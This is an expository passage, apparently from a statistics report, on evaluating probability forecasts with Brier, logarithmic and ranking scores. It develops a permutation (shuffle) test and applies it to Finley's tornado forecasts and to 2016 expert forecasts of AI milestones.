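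*Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* (Jolliffe and Stephenson, 2008) proves that a score that averages a separate penalty for each event cannot both reward honesty and treat all uninformed forecasts alike, which would give a single zero point for knowledge. If the score rewards honesty, a forecaster who believes that each event has probability b gets a better expected score by saying b than by saying anything else. But treating all uninformed forecasts alike requires every constant forecast to have the same expected score. The Brier score rewards honesty, since the term (p − b)² is smallest when p = b, so it cannot treat all uninformed forecasts alike.

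Jolliffe and Stephenson point out that the same forecasts can score worse than a constant forecast but better than random forecasts, even though both comparisons are uninformed. They suggest requiring a forecaster to beat the best uninformed forecast, which for the Brier score is always a constant. This standard is sensible for someone who means to use the probabilities exactly as stated. It is too strict as a test of knowledge, because a forecaster who knows which events are more likely can fail it through overconfidence alone.

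One of the AI models that Fezzi tested on cancer trials, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, fails it in this way. The chance that it rated a randomly chosen completed trial above a randomly chosen stopped one is 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5. Yet it scored 0.223, worse than either constant, having answered 0% or 100% for 85% of the trials. Fezzi then pulled the forecasts towards the middle with a curve fitted to other trials' outcomes. This left their order almost unchanged but improved the score to 0.148. The original forecasts therefore already contained information about the outcomes, though some of it came from a leak. The registry replaces a trial's planned number of patients with the actual number, which tends to be low for trials that stopped early. Without that field, the chance that the model rated the completed trial higher was still 0.72.

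### Finley's tornado forecasts

Finley's forecasts show the same conflict between comparisons, although they contain no probabilities. In the spring of 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, forecast whether conditions favored tornadoes in each of 18 districts, usually twice a day. The first column below gives Murphy's exact counts, which were rounded earlier in this report. The second column shows the average result of dealing out Finley's 100 tornado forecasts at random among the 2,803 occasions. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the “Odds Ratio” for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, makes the same comparison with whole numbers.

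| | Finley | Random reassignment, average |
|---|---|---|
| Hits (forecast, and a tornado occurred) | 28 | 1.8 |
| False alarms (forecast, but none occurred) | 72 | 98.2 |
| Misses (not forecast, but one occurred) | 23 | 49.2 |
| Correct negatives (not forecast, none occurred) | 2,680 | 2,653.8 |
| Share of forecasts that were right | 96.6% | 94.7% |

Finley reported the share of his tornado forecasts that were right. Two months later, the geologist G. K. Gilbert replied that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time. Gilbert was correct, but Finley had also correctly forecast 28 tornadoes, when about two would be expected by chance.

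Tornadoes occurred on 51 of the 2,803 occasions, so each randomly placed tornado forecast has a 51/2,803 chance of being a hit. A hundred of them give an average of 100 × 51/2,803 = 1.8 hits. By the same reasoning, the 2,703 forecasts of no tornado give an average of 2,703 × 2,752/2,803 = 2,653.8 correct negatives. Random reassignment therefore gets 2,655.6 forecasts right on average, compared with Finley's 2,708.

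The *Heidke skill score* expresses this gap as a share of the largest possible gap. EUMeTrain's *Heidke Skill Score (HSS)* gives the general form, which is the actual result minus the chance result, divided by the perfect result minus the chance result:

Heidke skill score = (2,708 − 2,655.6) / (2,803 − 2,655.6) = 52.4 / 147.4 ≈ 0.36

A forecaster who does no better than random reassignment scores 0, and a perfect forecaster scores 1. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from an Australian weather research centre, describes Finley's result as a 36% improvement over random chance.

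This is the shuffle under another name. A yes-or-no forecast is a probability of 1 or 0, so its squared gap is 0 when it is right and 1 when it is wrong, and the Brier score is simply the share of forecasts that were wrong. Finley scored 0.034, the average shuffle of his forecasts scores 0.053, and 1 − 0.034/0.053 gives the Heidke score again. "No tornado" every time scores 0.018. (The three Brier scores are new calculations.)

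Finley's forecasts score 36% better than random chance, but they do worse than always forecasting "no tornado". Mason (2007), in *Do High Skill Scores Mean Good Forecasts?*, puts that constant forecast in place of random chance in the same formula and gets −86%. The 2016 experts' score also depends on the comparison, though less strongly. By the same kind of formula, it is 20% better than the average shuffle and 1% better than the base-rate forecast (new calculations).

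One of Stephenson's examples shows why the share of correct forecasts is a poor guide to knowledge. Suppose Finley had tossed a coin each time he was about to forecast a tornado, and gone ahead only on heads. He would have had about 14 hits and 37 false alarms. Dropping half his tornado forecasts at random can't add knowledge, but it would have raised his share of correct forecasts from 96.6% to 97.4%. His Heidke score would have correctly fallen, from 0.36 to 0.26 (the 97.4% and 0.26 are new calculations).

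The Heidke score is named after a 1926 paper, but Murphy found that the mathematician M. H. Doolittle had derived it in 1888 from Finley's forecasts. Doolittle objected that the score still averages two very different kinds of forecast, and he wrote that removing chance from such a mixture "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent". A tornado followed 28% of Finley's tornado forecasts and 0.9% of the others, and those two percentages are more useful to a farmer than Finley's Heidke score of 0.36.

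They also show that Finley could have scored better with the same knowledge. If he had forecast a 28% chance of a tornado each time he said yes and 0.9% each time he said no, he would have scored 0.015, better than the 0.018 for never expecting a tornado (a new calculation, which uses hindsight to set the two percentages). His forecasts would have ranked the events in the same order, but with a smaller gap between the high and low forecasts.

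### The comparisons side by side

CAWCR advises weather forecasters that random chance is usually not the best comparison, and that the long-run average or a forecast of no change may be better. This is good advice for deciding whether to rely on a forecast. Forecasting tournaments also use no-change forecasts and forecasts that extend a past trend. Random reassignment is better for finding out whether an expert knew which events would come first, because the results of the other comparisons also depend on the level or spread of the forecasts. In the table below, the scores for the two constants other than 50%, the altered dates and the average shuffle are new calculations from Levermore's rounded forecasts.

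| Comparison | Score (experts: 0.2125) | What it holds fixed | What beating it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.25 | Nothing from the experts | The forecasts are better than having no view |
| Any probability at random | 0.33 | Nothing from the experts | Very little, since always saying 50% beats it too |
| 10%, 50% or 90% at random | 0.36 | The three allowed answers | Very little, since a cautious mix of answers is enough |
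| Dates stretched or shrunk | 0.23 to 0.25 | The order of the dates | The level is roughly right |
| Constant at the experts' average | 0.225 | The experts' level | The ordering is good enough to justify the spread |
| Base-rate forecast | 0.215 | The true share of events, known only afterwards | The ordering is good enough to make up for the spread and any error in level |
| Shuffle, on average | 0.27 | The experts' level and spread | The ordering carries some information, if the lead is too large for luck |

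## What a shuffle does to the Brier score and other measures

The experts' rounded forecasts had a Brier score of 0.2125, and randomly reassigning them gives an average score of 0.267. Algebra shows that this difference is exactly twice the covariance between forecasts and outcomes, and similar algebra works for other scores. The figures below for the 2016 milestones are new calculations from Levermore's dates and outcome judgments.

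### Splitting the Brier score into four parts

Write m for the forecaster's average forecast and b for the base rate. The gap between a forecast f and its outcome o has three pieces:

f − o = (f − m) − (o − b) + (m − b)

The piece f − m is how far this forecast lies above the forecaster's average, and o − b is the same thing for the outcome. The piece m − b is the error in level, which is the same for every event. Squaring the sum gives three squares and three cross-products. When we average over all events, the two cross-products that contain m − b disappear, because they multiply a constant by deviations that average zero. That leaves the formula that Yates calls the covariance decomposition:

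Brier score = average of (o − b)² + average of (f − m)² + (m − b)² − 2 × average of (f − m)(o − b)

The average of (o − b)² is the variance of the outcomes, which equals b(1 − b), the score of the base-rate forecast. The average of (f − m)² is the variance of the forecasts, and (m − b)² is the squared bias. The average of (f − m)(o − b) is the covariance of forecasts and outcomes, which is positive when the events that happened tended to get above-average forecasts. Twice the covariance is the *covariance term*, the only part that can lower the score.

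A shuffle keeps the same forecasts and outcomes, so it can change only the covariance. Across all possible shuffles, each event receives every forecast equally often, so the average of f − m for that event is zero, and the covariance averages zero too. Therefore:

average shuffled score − real score = 2 × covariance

| Part of the score | Experts | Average shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome variance | 0.2148 | 0.2148 |
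| Forecast variance | 0.0423 | 0.0423 |
| Squared bias | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Covariance term (subtracted) | 0.0547 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.2125 | 0.2672 |

(Each number is rounded separately. The experts' average forecast also happens to be 0.2125, which is a coincidence.)

For the four events A to D, the outcome variance is 0.25, the forecast variance is 0.10, the bias is zero and the covariance is 0.15. The formula gives a Brier score of 0.05 for the expert and an average of 0.35 across shuffles, the same values as before.

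The covariance equals b(1 − b) times the difference between the average forecast for events that happened and the average for events that didn't. The experts gave an average of 30% to the ten achieved milestones and 17% to the other 22.

Yates's own data show how much the total score can hide. He asked 38 people how likely the home team was to win each of 20 college basketball games. The best participant scored 0.176, with a covariance term of 0.127, so shuffling would have worsened the score to 0.304 on average. One near the middle of the group scored 0.243, slightly better than always saying 50%. But shuffling would have worsened that score by only 0.012, so this participant did passably by rarely giving an extreme forecast and knew little about which games the home team would win. The worst participant scored 0.369 and had a negative covariance. Dealing out those forecasts at random would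 have *improved* the score to 0.334. (The shuffled averages are new calculations from Yates's figures.)

### How much the score varies between shuffles

The covariance is zero only on average, and any single shuffle will have some covariance by luck. To find out how much, it helps to divide the covariance by the two standard deviations (the square roots of the variances), which turns it into a correlation. Jaffrey and Dushkoff (2020), in *Analytic Formulas for the Sample Moments of the Sample Correlation over Permutations*, show that the correlation across all shuffles of N pairs has an average of 0 and a variance of exactly 1/(N − 1), whatever the data look like. They confirmed their formulas by running through every shuffle of small random datasets. Since the rest of the Brier score stays fixed, it follows that:

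standard deviation of the shuffled score = 2 × (SD of forecasts) × (SD of outcomes) / √(N − 1)

For the 2016 milestones, the standard deviation is 2 × 0.206 × 0.464 / √31, or 0.034, so the experts' score is 1.6 standard deviations better than the average shuffle. Levermore's single shuffle scored 0.31, a little over one standard deviation worse than average. That difference is ordinary chance variation, but it made the experts' lead look like 0.10 when the average lead is 0.055.

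We can't tell how rare a lead of this size is from the standard deviation alone, because the shuffled scores may not follow a bell curve. Jaffrey and Dushkoff's formula for the third moment shows that the distribution of scores is lopsided when the forecasts and outcomes are both lopsided. Here both are lopsided in the same direction, since most forecasts are low and most milestones didn't happen. Large leads by luck are therefore somewhat more common than a bell curve implies, so it's better to count the shuffles exactly.

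### How large a lead to expect

A constant forecast equal to the experts' average has no forecast variance and no covariance, so the experts beat it only if their covariance term is larger than their forecast variance. The covariance term is larger with rounded forecasts (0.0547 against 0.0423) but slightly smaller with straight-line forecasts (0.0512 against 0.0520).

The same condition is easier to interpret as a slope. Covariance divided by forecast variance is the slope of the best-fitting line for outcomes against forecasts. The experts' slope is 0.65, so milestones with forecasts 10 percentage points higher happened about 6.5 points more often. Forecasts with any positive slope beat the average shuffle, but they need a slope above one half to beat the constant.

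A forecaster whose probabilities were exactly the true chances would have an expected slope of 1. If the experts' rounded forecasts had been the true chances, their expected lead over the shuffle would have been twice the forecast variance, or 0.085. Their actual lead was about two-thirds of that. The best possible arrangement of the same 32 forecasts, with the highest forecasts assigned to the milestones that were achieved, would have led by 0.155 and scored 0.1125. The experts' lead was therefore far below that of a perfect ordering, but closer to the lead their own stated uncertainty would predict.

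The lead also depends on boldness. If the experts had moved every forecast halfway towards the average forecast, the order of the forecasts would have stayed the same, but the covariance and the lead would have halved. The standard deviation of the shuffled scores would have halved too, so the experts would still be 1.6 standard deviations ahead. The correlation, which is 0.29 for the experts, is therefore better than the raw lead for comparing forecasters who differ in boldness.

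A forecaster can have a small lead without having missed anything. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, points out that someone who knows every patient's true risk will score close to the base-rate forecast if the risks are all similar. By contrast, when he simulated 300 patients with risks spread evenly from 0 to 100%, forecasting the true risks scored about 0.167, compared with roughly 0.25 for the base rate. If every patient had the same risk, the expected lead over a shuffle would be zero.

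### Two other ways to split the score

In Yates's formula the forecast variance makes the score worse, which seems to suggest that forecasters should give every event the same probability. Yates warned against reading it that way, because doing so would also remove the covariance. Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification*, avoids the problem by regrouping the terms. Writing s for the standard deviation of the forecasts and t for that of the outcomes:

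Brier score = (s − t)² + 2(st − covariance) + (m − b)²

None of the three terms can be negative, since two are squares and the covariance cannot exceed st. For the experts, the terms are 0.0664 for the mismatch in spread, 0.1361 for the shortfall in covariance and 0.0100 for bias. A shuffle changes only the shortfall, which rises to 0.1908 on average. The experts' shortfall is 29% smaller than this average, and that proportion equals their correlation.

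This version shows what a perfect forecast requires, but it is a poor guide for an imperfect forecaster. The experts' forecasts had a correlation of only 0.29 with the outcomes, so the best standard deviation for them was 0.13. Their actual standard deviation was 0.21, so the forecasts were already too bold, even though the outcomes had a standard deviation of 0.46. Even bolder forecasts would have reduced the mismatch but increased the shortfall by more.

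The most widely used split is one that Murphy published in 1973. It groups together all events with the same forecast and compares each group's forecast with how often its events happened:

| Forecast | Milestones | Achieved | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 43% |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 100% |

*Reliability* is the average squared gap between the forecasts and these shares, so lower is better. *Resolution* is the average squared gap between the shares and the base rate, so higher is better. *Uncertainty* is the variance of the outcomes. The Brier score is reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty, here 0.0183 − 0.0206 + 0.2148 = 0.2125.

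Resolution doesn't measure whether events given higher probabilities happen more often. Yates imagines a stock analyst whose shares always rise when he gives them a 20% chance of rising and never rise when he gives them 70%. His resolution is perfect, but the covariance between his forecasts and the outcomes is negative because he has the order exactly backwards. Many evaluations of AI forecasters still use resolution as a measure of ordering. *Foresight Arena*, for example, divides an AI agent's lead over a prediction market into a gain in resolution and a gain in reliability.

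A shuffle also doesn't bring resolution to zero, because small groups differ from the base rate by luck and squaring makes every difference positive. With K different forecasts for N events, the average resolution across all shuffles is the uncertainty times (K − 1)/(N − 1). That is 0.0139 for the rounded forecasts, two-thirds of the experts' actual resolution. For the straight-line forecasts, which have 15 different values, the experts' resolution rises to 0.097, but the average across shuffles is also 0.097. Most of those 15 values are each used for only one milestone, so the share achieved at that value can only be 0% or 100%.

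Siegert (2018), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, found the same upward bias in simulations. With 250 forecasts that took six different values, the usual estimate of resolution was about 11% too high on average. Corrections exist. The bias matters less in a large dataset, such as the one Li and colleagues used when they applied Murphy's split to a Claude model's forecasts on more than 1,100 questions, but with 32 milestones it can be larger than the true resolution.

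*Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (Arnold, Walz and colleagues, 2023) describes a newer version of Murphy's split that gives the backwards analyst no credit. It replaces the shares with the best-fitting set of shares that never fall as the forecast rises. Its average across shuffles is still above zero, though. The covariance term also gives the backwards analyst no credit, and its average across shuffles is zero, so it is the part of the Brier score to use for a question about ordering.

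### The logarithmic score

The *logarithmic score* penalizes a forecast by minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If an event happens, the penalty is 2.3 for a forecast of 10% and twice that, 4.6, for a forecast of 1%. The Brier penalty rises only from 0.81 to 0.98 between the same two forecasts.

The experts' logarithmic score is 0.646, compared with 0.796 for the average shuffle and 0.621 for the base-rate forecast. The experts still beat the shuffle, but they do worse than the base rate, which they narrowly beat on the Brier score. This is because six milestones that they put at 10% happened, and the logarithmic score penalizes such misses more heavily.

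The shuffle works in almost the same way for both scores. Since an outcome is either 0 or 1, the penalty for one event is:

penalty if it doesn't happen + o × (penalty if it happens − penalty if it doesn't)

Only the part with o depends on which forecast goes with which event. The bracket is 1 − 2f for the Brier score and minus the log-odds, −ln(f/(1 − f)), for the logarithmic score. The average lead over a shuffle is therefore the covariance of the outcomes with 2f for the Brier score and with the log-odds for the logarithmic score. The distance between two forecasts depends on which score is used. The step from 1% to 10% is as long as the step from 41% to 50% on the Brier scale, but more than six times as long in log-odds.

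Both scores must give the same p-value for Levermore's rounded forecasts. The log-odds of 10%, 50% and 90% are evenly spaced, like the probabilities themselves, so both scores rank the shuffles in the same order.

Yates preferred the Brier score to the logarithmic score because a single forecast of 0% or 100% that turns out wrong makes the logarithmic penalty infinite. Shuffling can cause this even when the expert made no such mistake. Suppose the expert in the four-event case gives 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, and the event given 0 doesn't happen. The expert's own score is finite, but half of the shuffles put the 0 on an event that happened, so the shuffled average is infinite. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) moved forecasts below 0.1% or above 99.9% to those limits. Doing the same in a shuffle would make the average lead depend heavily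 on a limit that the tester chose.

### The ranking score

The *ranking score* is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that didn't, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 on average and perfect ordering gives 1. Researchers usually call it AUC, for "area under the curve", because it equals the area under a particular graph.

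Mason (2007), in *Confidence Intervals and Hypothesis Tests*, calculates this measure by counting pairs. He had rainfall forecasts for 20 rainy seasons in Lusaka, Zambia, five of which were wet. The forecasts for those five were higher than the forecasts for 15, 13, 12, 10 and 8 of the 15 other seasons. Pairing each wet season with each of the others gives 75 pairs, and the wet season had the higher forecast in 58 of them, or 0.77.

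The 2016 milestones give 10 × 22 = 220 pairs of one achieved and one unachieved milestone. With the rounded forecasts:

- Poker, at 90%, beats all 22 unachieved milestones, for 22 points.
- The three achieved milestones at 50% each beat 18 and tie with 4, for 20 points each and 60 in total.
- The six achieved milestones at 10% each tie with 18 and lose to 4, for 9 points each and 54 in total.

The total is 136 of 220, or 0.62. More than half of the pairs, 120, are ties. Of the 100 pairs that the rounded forecasts distinguish, the experts ranked 76 correctly.

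*Areas beneath the relative operating characteristics (ROC) and relative operating levels (ROL) curves* (Mason and Graham, 2002) shows that this count is the Mann–Whitney U statistic. Ordinary statistical software can run the Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether the numbers in one group tend to be larger than those in another. For large samples without ties, the standard deviation of the ranking score across shuffles is √((N + 1)/(12 × achieved × unachieved)), which is 0.112 for the 2016 list. The many ties in the rounded forecasts reduce it to 0.084, so the software should correct for ties. Otherwise, the experts' result would look weaker than it is.

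Gneiting and Walz (2019), in *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves*, note that the ranking score stays the same under any transformation that keeps the forecasts in strict order. Errors in level and over- or underconfidence therefore don't affect it, but rounding can, because it creates ties. The experts' ranking score is 0.65 with the straight-line forecasts.

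The ranking score doesn't measure how far apart the forecasts are, as an example from football shows. Foulley (2021), in *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes*, tested a statistical model on 384 Champions League matches. Its forecasts of home wins and of draws had the same Brier score, about 0.185. But the covariance term was 0.119 for home wins and only 0.008 for draws, so nearly all the skill was in forecasting home wins. The ranking score for draws was 0.62, the same as the AI experts', even though the model gave draws an average chance of 22% when they happened and 20% when they didn't. A difference that small is of little practical use, but with so many matches, even this weak ordering was far too consistent to be luck.

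### Ranking by date

A tester can skip the conversion to probabilities and rank the milestones by the year in which experts gave them a 50% chance, with earlier dates counting as higher forecasts. This gives 134 of 220 pairs, or 0.61, which is lower than the straight-line 0.65 partly because this ranking ignores the experts' 10% dates. Six achieved and nine unachieved milestones are tied at 10 years.

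Comparing the predicted dates with the dates on which the milestones happened would be better still. *Kendall's rank correlation* does this by subtracting the number of pairs in the wrong order from the number in the right order, then dividing by the total number of pairs. *Spearman's rank correlation* is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. Gneiting and Walz show how both relate to the ranking score, which can still be calculated when we know only which side of a cut-off each outcome falls on.

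Most of the 32 milestones have no arrival date yet, which limits how much actual dates could add to the ranking score. The milestones make 496 pairs. In 220 of them, one milestone had happened by 2023 and the other hadn't, so the order is known. In 231, neither had happened, so the order is unknown. Actual dates would add at most the other 45 pairs, where both had happened and a tester could look up which came first. The experts' median dates are tied in 16 of those.

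A tester should drop the 231 pairs of unachieved milestones, because their order is unknown. Inventing arrival dates for these milestones would be a mistake, since it creates an order that nobody has observed. It would also be a mistake to correlate dates only among the ten achieved milestones. That would discard the 220 pairs that show whether experts expected the unachieved milestones to take longer, and it would not penalize experts for expecting Angry Birds within four years. The shuffle requires every milestone to have had the same amount of time to happen, so lists from surveys in different years need separate shuffles.

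When forecasters give a full probability curve over time, the *continuous ranked probability score* extends the Brier score to dates. Arnold and colleagues write it as the sum of the Brier scores at every possible cut-off, so the average lead over a shuffle of whole curves is the sum of the covariance terms at every cut-off. If the sum stops on the day of the check, the tester needn't assume anything about milestones that haven't happened. This score uses much more of what the experts said than a single cut-off does, but it requires the date of each achievement, and Levermore recorded only whether each had happened.

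### Choosing a measure

Which forecaster is better can depend on the measure. Turtel and colleagues trained copies of one language model to forecast news events, each with a different scoring rule as its reward. On 965 new questions, the copy trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score and the best ranking score, while the copy trained on the logarithmic score had the best logarithmic score. The margins between those two copies were very small. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) gives a clearer example, in which one type of model ranked cases slightly better but another gave much more accurate probabilities. The second type is the better choice for someone who wants to act on the probabilities, although the first does better on a test of ordering alone.

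The 2016 experts did better than the average shuffle on every measure in the table, but by different margins. The table gives each margin in standard deviations.

| Measure | Rounded forecasts | Straight-line forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Logarithmic score | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Ranking score | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Ranking by the 50% dates gives only 1.0.

The Brier score gives the most weight to forecasts far from the average, and in the rounded data the poker forecast is the farthest. If the disputed poker milestone counted as a failure, the experts' average lead on the Brier score would fall by 79%, from 0.055 to 0.012. Their ranking score would fall from 0.62 to 0.55, losing 57% of its lead over guessing. The extra weight is reasonable if experts make bold forecasts only when they have good grounds, but it means that one or two judgments about outcomes can greatly change the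 result for a short list of events.

The ranking score is therefore the better main measure when the question is only which events come first, especially if the probabilities come from a rough conversion. The Brier score is better when the experts stated the probabilities themselves and the test is also meant to assess their confidence. It can also be compared directly with published scores like Levermore's. The logarithmic score is most useful for long lists with many rare events, where the difference between 1% and 10% matters, provided nobody answered 0% or 100%.

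## Running the test on the 2016 AI milestones

The experts' Brier score was 1.6 standard deviations better than the average shuffled score. The p-value, which is how often luck would produce a score at least as good, depends on the whole range of shuffled scores. Levermore did not calculate one, so all the p-values below for the 2016 milestones are new calculations from his published table.

### The procedure

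1. Fix the forecasts and the outcomes. Write down one probability and one outcome (1 or 0) for each event, and change neither after this point.
2. Choose the measure, such as the Brier score or the ranking score, and the number of shuffles.
3. Score the real assignment of forecasts to events.
4. Put the forecasts in random order and deal them out to the events without replacement, so that each forecast goes to exactly one event. An event may get its own forecast back.
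5. Score the shuffled assignment and record the result. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the chosen number of shuffles is complete.
6. Count the shuffles that scored at least as well as the real assignment, including ties, and calculate:

p-value = (1 + shuffles at least as good) / (1 + shuffles)

If 1,150 of 9,999 shuffles do at least as well as the experts, the p-value is 1,151/10,000, or about 0.115. The average of the recorded scores is also worth reporting, because the p-value doesn't show how large the experts' lead is.

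When forecasts are rounded, many shuffles have exactly the same score as the real assignment. A computer can miss these ties because adding the same numbers in a different order may change the last digit. Rounding the scores to ten decimal places before comparing them avoids the problem.

### Why the formula adds 1

If the forecasts carry no information, the real assignment is equivalent to another random one. Its score is then equally likely to hold any rank among the 10,000 scores (one real and 9,999 shuffled), so it has a 5% chance of being among the best 500. Adding 1 to both numbers counts the real assignment as one of the 10,000.

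Without the 1s, the p-value comes out too small. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) derives how often this produces a false alarm when scores have no ties. Uninformed forecasts would get a p-value of 0.05 or less 9.5% of the time with 20 shuffles, 5.9% with 100, and 5.1% with 1,000. The error is small for a single test with many shuffles, but it can ruin a large set of tests. In one of the paper's examples, a researcher tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 will get a p-value of exactly zero, and no correction for the number of tests can remove them.

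One shuffle can establish little, because the smallest possible p-value is then (1 + 0)/(1 + 1), or 0.5, however badly the shuffled forecasts do.

### How many shuffles to run

Researchers often just pick a number of shuffles around 1,000, according to *Sequential Monte-Carlo testing by betting* (Fischer and Ramdas, 2024). A random sample of shuffles only estimates the p-value that all possible shuffles would give, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/shuffles). For a true p-value of 0.115, the standard error is 0.032 with 100 shuffles, 0.010 with 1,000 and 0.003 with 10,000.

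Running too few shuffles can change whether the result falls below the 0.05 threshold. Under Levermore's first set of outcome judgments, the exact p-value is 0.028, but a tester who ran only 99 shuffles would get a p-value above 0.05 about one time in seven. With 9,999 shuffles this would practically never happen, and a computer can score that many assignments of 32 forecasts in about a second.

The tester should choose the number of shuffles in advance, to avoid adding more until the p-value falls below 0.05. Cha, Lee and colleagues (2026) add in *More Permutations Do Not Always Increase Power* that 999 or 9,999 shuffles are slightly better than 1,000 or 10,000 for a 5% threshold. With 999 shuffles, the p-value is 0.05 or less if at most 49 of them do as well as the real assignment. With 1,000 the limit is still 49, so the extra shuffle can only make the test harder to pass. Using the round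 number lowers the chance of detecting real information by at most 0.3 percentage points, which is little reason to distrust older tests.

Fischer and Ramdas offer a method that lets testers stop shuffling whenever they like. An imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and, before each shuffle, bets on whether it will score worse than the real assignment. If the forecasts carry no information, the odds are fair and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. Reaching 20 dollars is therefore evidence at the 5% level that the forecasts carry information, even if nobody planned when to stop. This saves time when each shuffle takes minutes or hours to score. Brier scores are quick to compute, so a fixed number of shuffles is simpler.

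### Changing the rules of the shuffle

Drawing the same shuffle twice by chance doesn't invalidate the test. Phipson and Smyth show that it makes the formula slightly too cautious when there are few distinct arrangements. For example, two groups of five have 252 possible arrangements. If none of 100 shuffles is as good as the real arrangement, the formula gives 0.0099, while the exact value is 0.0080. Levermore's rounded forecasts have more than 84 million distinct arrangements, so repeats make no practical difference.

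Sampling forecasts with replacement changes the null hypothesis. If a tester picks a forecast at random for each milestone and puts it back before picking the next, 36% of the draws contain no 90% forecast and 26% contain two or more. The average score is still 0.267, and the standard deviation rises only from 0.034 to 0.035. But the level and spread of the forecasts now vary from draw to draw, so a draw can score well or badly for reasons unrelated to how forecasts are matched to milestones. The null hypothesis becomes that someone drew a new set of forecasts from the same distribution as the experts' forecasts, rather than that someone assigned the experts' own set to the milestones at random.

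If no event can keep its own forecast, the average shuffle score gets worse, as in the four-event case. For the 2016 milestones it would rise only slightly, from 0.267 to 0.269. More seriously, the p-value may no longer be valid. Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, prove that the usual p-value is valid when combining any two allowed shuffles gives another allowed shuffle. That condition fails if every forecast must move, because swapping two forecasts twice puts both back where they started.

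*Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* (Ramdas, Barber and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that can be adapted to forecasts. Suppose events A and B happen and C and D don't. The tester allows only three assignments: the real one, one that swaps A's forecast with C's and B's with D's, and one that swaps A's with D's and B's with C's. Both swaps put the same two forecasts on A and B, so they have the same score. A forecaster who knows nothing therefore beats both of them half the time and gets a p-value of 1/3. A valid test would give a p-value that low at most a third of the time.

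Ramdas and colleagues also give a fix that makes the p-value valid for any set of allowed shuffles. The tester draws one extra shuffle from the set and combines its inverse with each of the other shuffles before scoring. For a list of forecasts, however, there is rarely a good reason to restrict the set in this way, and allowing every shuffle avoids the problem.

### Levermore's single shuffle

Levermore used a random number generator to give each milestone another milestone's forecast. The reassigned forecasts scored 0.31, compared with 0.21 for the experts' real ones. He concluded that this was slight evidence that the experts were right about which areas of AI would progress fastest. He added that AI had progressed faster than they had forecast in text generation and coding, and slower in game playing and robotics.

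His wording suggests that he didn't let any milestone keep its own forecast, but that hardly matters with a single draw. Whether he used one draw or many matters much more. If he assigned each rounded forecast once, the only possible score that rounds to 0.31 is 0.3125. In that case, the 90% forecast went to a milestone that AI had not achieved, and only one of the seven 50% forecasts went to a milestone that it had.

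Levermore's first version of the article also gives 0.31, though he later changed his judgments on StarCraft and explaining game moves. He may not have updated the figure, or the change may have made no difference. When forecasts are randomly reassigned, those two milestones get the same forecast about 60% of the time, and swapping their outcomes then doesn't change the score. Levermore counts ten milestones as achieved in both versions, so the range of possible shuffled scores is also the same.

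### Counting every shuffle

There are about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways to order 32 forecasts, but most are duplicates because 24 of the rounded forecasts are 10% and seven are 50%. The single 90% forecast can go to any of the 32 milestones. The seven 50% forecasts can then go to the remaining 31 milestones in 2,629,575 ways, and the 10% forecasts fill the rest. That makes 84,146,400 distinct arrangements, all equally likely, so we can calculate the p-value exactly without random shuffles.

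In the worst arrangement, all eight of the higher forecasts fall on milestones that AI had not achieved. The ten achieved milestones then all have forecasts of 10% and add 0.81 each to the sum of squared gaps. The fourteen unachieved milestones at 10% add 0.01 each, the seven at 50% add 0.25 each, and the one at 90% adds 0.81. The total is 8.1 + 0.14 + 1.75 + 0.81 = 10.8.

Now swap a 50% forecast on a failure with a 10% forecast on an achievement. The 50% forecast still adds 0.25, but the 10% forecast now adds 0.01 instead of 0.81, so the total falls by 0.8. Moving the 90% forecast to an achievement saves twice as much, because its own squared gap also falls from 0.81 to 0.01. Write W for the number of 50% forecasts that fall on achievements, plus 2 if the 90% forecast does. Then:

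Brier score = (10.8 − 0.8 × W) / 32

Three of the experts' 50% forecasts and their 90% forecast were for milestones that were achieved, so W is 5 and the score is 6.8/32 = 0.2125.

An arrangement can reach W = 5 in two ways:

- The 90% forecast falls on one of the ten achievements, three 50% forecasts fall on the other nine, and four fall on the 22 failures. There are 10 × 84 × 7,315 = 6,144,600 such arrangements.
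- The 90% forecast falls on one of the 22 failures, five 50% forecasts fall on the ten achievements, and two fall on the other 21 failures. There are 22 × 252 × 210 = 1,164,240 such arrangements.

Together these are 8.7% of all arrangements. Repeating the count for every value of W gives the full distribution.

| W | Brier score | Share of shuffles | Share at least this good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3375 | 3.0% | 100% |
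| 1 (Levermore's shuffle) | 0.3125 | 14.2% | 97.0% |
| 2 | 0.2875 | 26.0% | 82.8% |
| 3 | 0.2625 | 26.8% | 56.8% |
| 4 | 0.2375 | 18.6% | 30.0% |
| 5 (the experts) | 0.2125 | 8.7% | 11.5% |
| 6 | 0.1875 | 2.4% | 2.8% |
| 7 or more | 0.1625 or better | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The experts' exact p-value is 0.115, so randomly reassigned forecasts would score at least as well about one time in nine. As a check on the code, running 9,999 random shuffles on the same data should give a p-value between about 0.109 and 0.121 in 19 runs out of 20. The ranking score also gives 0.115, because the same arrangements do at least as well as the real one on that measure.

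Levermore's shuffle scored 0.31, which was unlucky, since only 17% of shuffles do that badly or worse. It made the experts' lead look almost twice as large as the average of 0.055, though he drew only a modest conclusion from it.

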